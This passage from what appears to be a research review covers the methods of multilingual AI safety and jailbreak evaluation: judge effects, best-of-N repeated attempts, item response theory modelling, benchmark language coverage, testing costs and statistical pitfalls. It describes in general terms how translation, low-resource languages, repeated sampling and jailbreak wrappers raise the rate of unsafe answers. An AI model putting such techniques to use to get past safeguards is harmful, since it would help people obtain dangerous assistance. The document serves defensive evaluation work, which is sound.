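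Changing the judge usually affects the overall result more than the comparisons within it. In the pilot by Zhou and colleagues, switching judges nearly tripled the overall share of unsafe responses but changed the effect of translating the harmful action only from 11.5 to 9.9 points. A strict judge is strict with every version of a request, so much of its strictness cancels out in a comparison, but not if it is stricter in one language than in another. In the joint exercise by government institutes, for example, the judge's ratings differed from people's far more often in Japanese than in Korean.

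### One attempt or ten

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. A study that counts any success in ten attempts will therefore report a rate about nine times as high as a study that makes a single attempt.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which a newer attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The newer attack was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, while the older one had a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

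They also sent plain harmful requests 50 times each to a small version of Llama 2, set to respond more randomly than usual. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the most successful of 17 jailbreak methods scored about 88% on the same model, also with around 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from repetition.

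Repeating attempts can also create a gap between languages with the same average success rate. Suppose that in English 10% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, while in Hausa every request succeeds 10% of the time. With one attempt per request, the success rate is 10% in both languages. With ten attempts, the share of requests that succeed at least once stays at 10% in English but rises to 65% in Hausa.

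A milder version of this pattern occurs in real models. Zhang and colleagues sent every prompt ten times and found that more prompts produced both safe and unsafe answers in low-resource languages. Studies that count an attack as successful if any of several attempts gets an unsafe answer will therefore tend to report larger gaps between languages than studies that average the attempts. Both measures are useful, since an ordinary user may ask once and a determined attacker may ask fifty times, but their results shouldn't be mixed in one table.

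### What counts as success

Studies also differ in which responses they count as failures. In the invented test above, unsafe answers make up 10% of the responses in language A and 8% in language B. If the tester counts every response that isn't a refusal, the figures become 15% and 78%, and language B looks about five times as dangerous as language A even though the responses haven't changed.

Studies also differ in how they count empty responses. Ceccatelli and colleagues counted them as refusals because a blank answer suggests that the model declined, while Zhou and colleagues treated them as missing data. Zhang and colleagues scored responses from 1 to 5 and counted a refusal that leaked a few useful details as unsafe. A stricter definition of unsafe help might exclude such a response.

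Some prompts that tests label harmful are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the prompts in that comparison had succeeded without any jailbreak. The prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of ten prompts about politics clearly broke the rules it was supposed to test. In MultiJail, a language model rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or open to a harmless reading. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A test may lower a model's score for answering such a question.

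### Separating the causes

A single success rate combines the model's safety, the difficulty of the prompts and the effects of language. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. Here the students are AI models, the questions are harmful prompts and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

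They sent MultiJail's 315 prompts in ten languages to 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Most models ran at four settings that control randomness, which made 61 configurations. With ten attempts per prompt, this produced 1.9 million responses, and GPT-5.2 judged them. The probability that configuration j responds safely to prompt i in language l is:

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (βᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ)])

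The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other terms, with invented values for one model and one Swahili prompt, are:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| θⱼ | How safe the configuration is in English | 2.0 |
| δⱼₗ | How much safer or less safe it is in this language | −0.3 |
| βᵢ | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | 0.5 |
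| γₗ | Extra difficulty shared by all prompts in this language | 0.2 |
| τᵢₗ | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | 0 |
| αᵢ | How sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones | 1 |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, so the bracket is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the chance of a safe response is 82%. In Swahili, the bracket is 1.7 − 0.7 = 1.0 and the chance falls to 73%. If something about this Swahili prompt raised τ to 2, the chance would fall to 27%. The equation attributes that drop to the prompt, whereas a plain success rate would count it against the model.

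The equation alone cannot separate γ from τ. If every Swahili prompt is harder by the same amount, the equation can express this as one large γ or as 315 equal values of τ. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed about equally hard in every language, kept τ close to zero for those prompts, and favoured small values of τ for the rest.

The researchers tested their method of choosing anchors on simulated data. When half of the prompts had real gaps like those in their results, 27% of the chosen anchors were wrong, compared with 50% for a random choice. When all the gaps went in the same direction, 60% were wrong, which is worse than chance. The estimated gaps for individual prompts are therefore less certain than the general results. When the researchers replaced English with another language as the reference point, on average only about half of the 100 largest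 gaps stayed the same.

The main result held whichever reference language was used. Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, and the number stayed between 19 and 22 with other reference languages. The 22 were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Anthropic's five. Because several configurations belong to the same model, the result rests on fewer models than "22 of 61" suggests. With one configuration per model, six of 16 were least safe in English.

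Across its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The gap was larger in the versions that don't reason before answering (35.4% and 18.8%). The researchers read 300 prompt-response pairs from the configurations that were worst in English and confirmed that these configurations gave detailed help in English but brief refusals in low-resource languages.

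In a repeat of the analysis with prompts from XSafety, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. But eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok configurations in that group, so a model's least safe language depends partly on the prompts.

Translation quality explained only roughly 1% of the remaining variation between prompts (its correlation with τ was about −0.10). Bad translations may still have seriously distorted the prompts they affected. Only 40 of the 945 translations that people rated were really poor, and a problem this rare can't explain much of the total variation. Six severe mistranslations were among the prompts with the largest gaps. However, the car question also had a very large gap in Thai, and that version was not one of the six, so mistranslation is probably not the only reason for the question's unusual results.

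Cultural differences may explain some of the rest. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts that had very large gaps and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to American Social Security numbers.

The terms for individual prompts (τ) also improved predictions. When the researchers held back a fifth of the data at random, the full equation gave a safe response a higher probability of being safe than an unsafe one in 94% of comparisons, against 89% without τ. It also predicted results well in a language it hadn't been fitted to (87.5%). For a developer whose models it hadn't been fitted to, a table of average results for each prompt and language did slightly better than the equation.

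Models could also have looked safer in the other languages than in English because they failed to understand the prompts. Zhang and colleagues checked this only for Grok, the only model family in which they saw possible signs of the problem. Using a smaller GPT model, they found comprehension failure in 2.2% of responses in the three low-resource languages, with the highest rate in Javanese (4.0%). Removing those responses changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point, and Grok's unsafe rate was still 6 to 10 points higher in English than in the other three languages.

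The check may have missed some failures, because it counted any response that engaged with the content as understood, even if the model had missed the point. But undetected failures would have to be several times as common as the detected ones to close the gap. Comprehension failure was far more common in the smaller open models tested in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. In the test by Akinode and colleagues, most responses in Amharic, a language that MultiJail doesn't include, were comprehension failures. The low figure for Grok is therefore not a reason to skip the check for a small open model, or for Grok in Amharic.

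## How many languages and input types testing covers

Even a well-measured result applies only to the languages, input types and attacks tested. No public test seems to cover attacks in more than 100 languages, even as typed text, so none combines that breadth with images, speech and documents. The widest test of attacks that rely on translation alone covers 79 languages, and the widest that also adds jailbreaks covers 60, both using only text.

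Tests with many attack methods tend to ignore language. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, assembled 13 jailbreak methods for models that read images and tried them on 18 models. They compared their collection with five earlier ones by the number of risk categories, attacks and defences, among other things, but did not count languages. Some of the main public tests are:

| Test | Languages | Input types | Adversarial methods | Human part |
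|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migone | 79 | Text | Plain translation | Checked a sample of translations (according to Welo Data) |
| Neuwinger and colleagues | 60 | Text | Plain and localised requests, added jailbreaks | Checked prompts in 11 languages |
| Malik and colleagues | 12 | Text, image | Plain requests, typographic images, perturbations | Chose among translations |
| Atil and colleagues | 10 | Text | Plain requests, two jailbreak methods | Checked labels in nine languages |
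| Shi and colleagues | 10 | Text with images | Harmful text, harmful images | Checked a sample of labels |
| Peng and colleagues | 9 | Speech, text | Eight methods | Made some of the recordings |
| Akinode and colleagues | 8 | Text | Translated, adapted and locally written requests | Corrected translations, labelled responses in six languages |
| Marx and Dunaiski | 5 | Text | Scripted and live conversations | Attacked the models directly |
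| Savoldi and colleagues | 5 | Speech, text | Spoken requests, added silence or noise | Made the recordings |
| Theocharopoulos and colleagues | 4 | Documents | Hidden instructions | None reported |
| Jia and colleagues | Not counted | Text with images | 13 methods | Chose the topics |

These tests cover at most 79 languages for text, 12 for images, nine for speech and four for instructions hidden in documents. *Hidden in Memory* used documents in 20 languages but left the planted instructions in English. Some image tests cover more languages, but they measure ability rather than robustness. *All Languages Matter*, for example, tests whether models understand culturally varied pictures and questions in 100 languages.

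A test that covers many languages can also miss a weakness if it uses too few methods. In the 60-language test by Neuwinger and colleagues, the small open model Apertus v1.5 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.8% of requests with local content. The rate was 24.6% when the researchers wrapped such requests in jailbreaks. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B stayed at about 0.1% or below in both cases. Human raters made 600 judgements of the prompts, covering only 11 of the 60 languages.

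### What reviews of the field have counted

Many multilingual tests exist. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) covers more than 2,000 non-English benchmarks published between 2021 and 2024. But few of the tests in later reviews combine safety, low-resource languages and non-text inputs.

Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 works, 27 on safety and 10 on general ability. Thirty-four used only text. The other three were MuTox, which covers toxic speech in 30 languages; BharatBench, which tests general ability in Indian languages; and the image benchmark by Shi et al. The review left out multilingual speech tests such as those by Peng et al. and Savoldi et al., so the overall share of text-only tests is probably a little lower.

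Nine of the ten ability benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, but only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks did. Researchers can evidently collect data in these languages, but have mostly done so for purposes other than safety testing. Mustafa and Wu also found that 18 of the safety benchmarks made no real provision for dialects or code-switching. That figure is less certain because it depends on one author's scores on a 0-to-2 scale. When the other author rescored 12 of the works, agreement on this item was among the lowest.

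Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues at Microsoft Research India (2026) mapped 51 multilingual benchmarks in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*. The benchmarks cover 219 languages, but 82 of these appear in only one benchmark, so their results can't be compared across benchmarks. The researchers also counted every pairing of a dataset with a language. They report roughly 25 pairings that concern safety or toxicity, but their percentages imply about 100 out of 2,400. By the higher count, only about eight of the safety or toxicity pairings involve languages in the two lowest of six resource levels, although those levels account for a third of all pairings.

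Uppadhyay and colleagues found that developers reported safety results in several languages for only four of 23 model releases between 2024 and 2026: Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies selected from about 1,500 search results. The general safety benchmarks with a reported language count cover 10 to 17 languages, and there were fewer benchmarks for African languages than for those of other multilingual regions. Jain and colleagues' survey of multimodal attacks sorts them by the attacker's aim and access, but not by language.

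Both reviews covered only English-language publications, and Jain and colleagues also excluded preprints. A test of a Korean model published only in Korean would be missing from both. The reviews therefore show which tests are rare in the English-language literature, but they can't establish that nobody has run them.

### What "over 100 languages" can mean

When a company says that its model or filter supports 100 languages, it may mean that the system accepts text in those languages. This requires little, since a byte-level tokenizer can represent any script. The company may also mean that the training data included those languages. Aya 101 was trained on Yoruba, yet Anyanwu and colleagues found that it failed to understand most of their Yoruba prompts.

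A tester may also count the languages into which a program can translate prompts. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* describes a test in six languages that used NLLB-200, a free translation program that supports 200 languages. The program could have produced prompts in many more languages within hours, but nobody would have known which prompts still made sense. The most useful count includes only languages with validated results, where the tester has measured how often the system fails and speakers of the language have checked the prompts and labels.

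Reported language coverage varies widely among guard models. Qwen3Guard's developers report 119 languages and PolyGuard's report 17. According to Sabadin and colleagues, the multilingual data behind such claims relies heavily on machine translation of English safety data. Mustafa and Wu report that 77% of PolyGuard's 1.91 million training examples were translated. Sabadin and colleagues tested 11 languages, less than a tenth of the number claimed for Qwen3Guard. PolyGuard had been trained on all 11, but its results in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters were still close to guessing.

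Another guard model, DuoGuard, is claimed to support 29 languages, but Mustafa and Wu found that its developers had evaluated it in only four, all high-resource.

Lakera, a company that sells security software for AI systems, advertises that its filter "understands 100+ languages". It also promises "ongoing support for image and audio contexts", which could mean the filter already checks images and sound or that the company is still working on it. The advertisement gives no results for individual languages, so it doesn't show how well the filter works in them. A buyer could ask which languages were tested and, for each language, the number of prompts, the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless messages blocked.

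### How many test cells there are

MultiJail has 315 prompts. Sending each one ten times in 100 languages and four input types would produce

315 × 100 × 4 × 10 = 1,260,000 responses

from one model, before the tester varied the method of attack. Ten methods would make 100 × 4 × 10 = 4,000 test cells and 12.6 million responses. Even that is an undercount, because models read a PDF and a Word file differently and a fair test of speech needs several voices per language. Some cells would also stay empty, since many languages have no usable synthetic voice.

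Human checking is harder to scale than generating responses, of which Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million for a single study. If native speakers labelled 100 responses in each of the 4,000 cells, at a minute each, this would take about 6,700 hours. Professionals earned $19 to $54 an hour adapting prompts for RTP-LX, a toxicity benchmark in 28 languages, according to Mustafa and Wu. At those rates, labelling one model's responses would cost $127,000 to $360,000, which a large developer could easily afford but most academic groups could not. Both would also have to find native speakers of 100 languages who were willing to read harmful text.

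Translations need checking too. For *AfriGuard* (2026), a collection of safety data in African languages, annotators checked Google Translate's output for unnatural phrasing and changes of intent, and the researchers corrected the faulty items. A test in 100 languages would have to repeat that work in each one.

A tester can reduce the number of cells by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. Each language then appears at least once with each method and each input type, and each method appears at least once with each input type. There are 100 × 10 = 1,000 pairs of language and method, and a cell can cover only one of them, so this design needs at least 1,000 cells. That number is also enough if the tester rotates the input types. With three languages, three methods and three input types, the same idea needs nine cells out of 27:

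| | Plain request | Role-play | Logic puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | Text | Image | Speech |
| **Hausa** | Image | Speech | Text |
| **Quechua** | Speech | Text | Image |

This design never tests role-play in a Hausa image. If the model refuses every other combination but complies with that one, the tester will miss the failure. Such three-way effects are plausible, since the jailbreak instruction that Derner and Batistič added to images helped against one model in most languages but not all. The design also leaves the cause of a successful attack unclear. If role-play in spoken Hausa succeeds, the cause could be the method, the speech or the combination, and the tester has to run the neighbouring tests to find out.

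Testers could also pick 20 of the 100 languages at random and test them in full, which would take 800 cells and give a fair estimate of the average across languages. But an attacker looks for exceptions, and if five of the 100 languages have a serious weakness, a random sample of 20 will miss all five about 32% of the time.

A tester could instead test every cell with a few prompts, then test the worst cells further. This finds large weaknesses but often misses moderate ones. If a model gives unsafe help on 5% of attempts in a cell, 20 prompts will produce no unsafe answer 36% of the time.

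Models were already learning from about 100 languages when Microsoft (2022) considered it unlikely that anyone would build benchmarks for all languages and tasks. Researchers have also tried to predict results in untested languages from results in tested ones. The equation by Zhang and colleagues did this fairly well, but only among the ten languages in MultiJail. Such predictions can help a tester decide which languages to test next, but they are poor evidence that an unusual language is safe, because they depend on it resembling the tested ones.

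### False alarms among 100 languages

Suppose a model is equally safe in English and 100 other languages, and a tester compares each of the 100 with English at the usual 5% significance level. About five languages will seem different by chance. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 100 comparisons each language is tested at 0.05%. Holm's method, which Zhou and colleagues used, is slightly less strict. It sorts the results from strongest to weakest, tests the strongest at 5% ÷ 100 and the next at 5% ÷ 99, and so on, stopping at the first that fails.

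Strong effects remain significant after such corrections. When Zhou and colleagues compared two partly Spanish versions of each request on Mistral Small 4, the model refused only one of the two versions for 30 requests, and in 28 of those cases it refused the same version. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 1.15 million tries, so the result would still be significant if it were one of 100 comparisons.

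Ranking the languages creates a similar problem, because one of them always comes last. Sabadin and colleagues simulated tests in which every language had the same true error rate of 10% and measured the average gap between the best and worst results:

| Cases per language | 2 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages | 100 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 points | 9.2 points | 11.1 points | about 15 points |
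| 400 | 1.7 points | 4.6 points | 5.6 points | about 7.5 points |
| 800 | 1.2 points | 3.3 points | 4.0 points | about 5.3 points |

(The simulations stop at 20 languages. The last column uses the standard formula for the range of normally distributed values, which closely reproduces the other columns.)

If a model is tested with 100 prompts in each of 100 languages, its unsafe rate could range from 3% in the best language to 18% in the worst even if there is no real difference between the languages. To check for this, Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the results among the languages many times, keeping the number of cases in each language fixed. If the observed gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

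They also calculate that a test with about 200 cases per language has an 80% chance of detecting a single language with an error rate of 20% when the others are at 10%. Detecting one at 15% takes about 800 cases per language. These figures are for up to 20 languages, and testing 100 languages would take somewhat more cases in each. MultiJail's 315 prompts could therefore reveal large differences but not small ones, and the 75 prompts in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* are too few for either. Repeating each prompt ten times doesn't solve this, because ten answers to one question reveal little about how the model would answer other questions.

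A strict correction also makes it easier to miss a real weakness, which in safety testing is often a more serious mistake than a false alarm. A tester can avoid much of this trade-off by flagging languages at the ordinary 5% level, then retesting only those languages with new prompts. Of five false alarms in the first round, an average of 0.25 would be flagged again in the second.

### Which languages to test first

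The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) proposes a way to divide up the work. The Forum is an industry body for leading AI developers, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Its July brief suggests three tiers:

- full testing for a set of high-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of likely attackers, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources
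- basic testing for additional languages
- a minimum level of safety, plus targeted research, for low-resource languages.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends covering more languages for jailbreaks and other adversarial tests than for ordinary use, because an attacker can exploit any language, including one in which the model has few ordinary users. The brief doesn't give a number of languages for any tier or define the minimum level.

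The main objection to choosing languages by number of speakers is that attackers don't need to speak a language to use it, because they can translate the request and the answer by machine. In the 2023 test by Yong and colleagues, GPT-4 complied with far more harmful requests in Scots Gaelic, which has fewer than 100,000 speakers, than in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions. Choosing languages by number of speakers would probably have left out Scots Gaelic.

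A widely spoken language can be low-resource, as Mustafa and Wu note of Bengali, which has about 230 million native speakers. Speaker counts also don't reflect variation within a language. A tester who chose standard Arabic for its many speakers would learn little about the dialects most of them use in conversation.

The number of speakers still matters for everyday harm, since a weakness in Bengali affects far more ordinary users than one in Scots Gaelic. Testing for everyday harm therefore needs its own list of languages. The Forum's other criteria help somewhat, although choosing languages by available resources favours those that already have the most tests.

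For jailbreaks, a better guide to which languages to test would be how well the model understands each one and how rarely it refuses requests in it. A developer could check understanding by sending harmless questions in several hundred languages, which takes little effort and carries little risk, and then run attacks in every language the model understands. The developer would need to repeat the check with each new version, because a model that gives no harmful answers in a language only because it understands it poorly can start giving them when it improves.

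Tests on the most dangerous subjects face further limits. The Frontier Model Forum notes that export-control law may restrict who can read a prompt about weapons, and that sending such prompts to translators or translation services makes a leak more likely. Each language also needs a tester who is fluent in it and expert in the subject. Coverage of these risks is therefore likely to remain narrower than coverage of general harms, even though a failure could do much more harm.

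### AILuminate

AILuminate, a set of safety benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, currently tests 12 categories of harm using typed text in English, French and, to a limited extent, Chinese, according to MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate*. A pilot collection of more than 7,000 prompts combines text with images in languages that include Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. The developers write these prompts for each local context instead of translating them from English, and native speakers check them. In March 2026, MLCommons planned a first release to researchers for that summer, according to its paper *The Performance and Representation Gap*.

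A separate AILuminate benchmark tests models against jailbreaks, using text alone and text with images. MLCommons has published it as a draft, version 0.5. It compares a model's ordinary safety score with its score under attack, and all 39 models tested scored lower under attack. The benchmarks do not yet cover speech or uploaded documents.

If the pilot's 7,000 prompts were spread evenly over the five languages named, each would have about 1,400. By Sabadin and colleagues' calculation, that is enough to detect a five-percentage-point difference between languages. But each of the 12 categories of harm would have only about 117 prompts per language, too few to reliably detect even a ten-point difference within a category.
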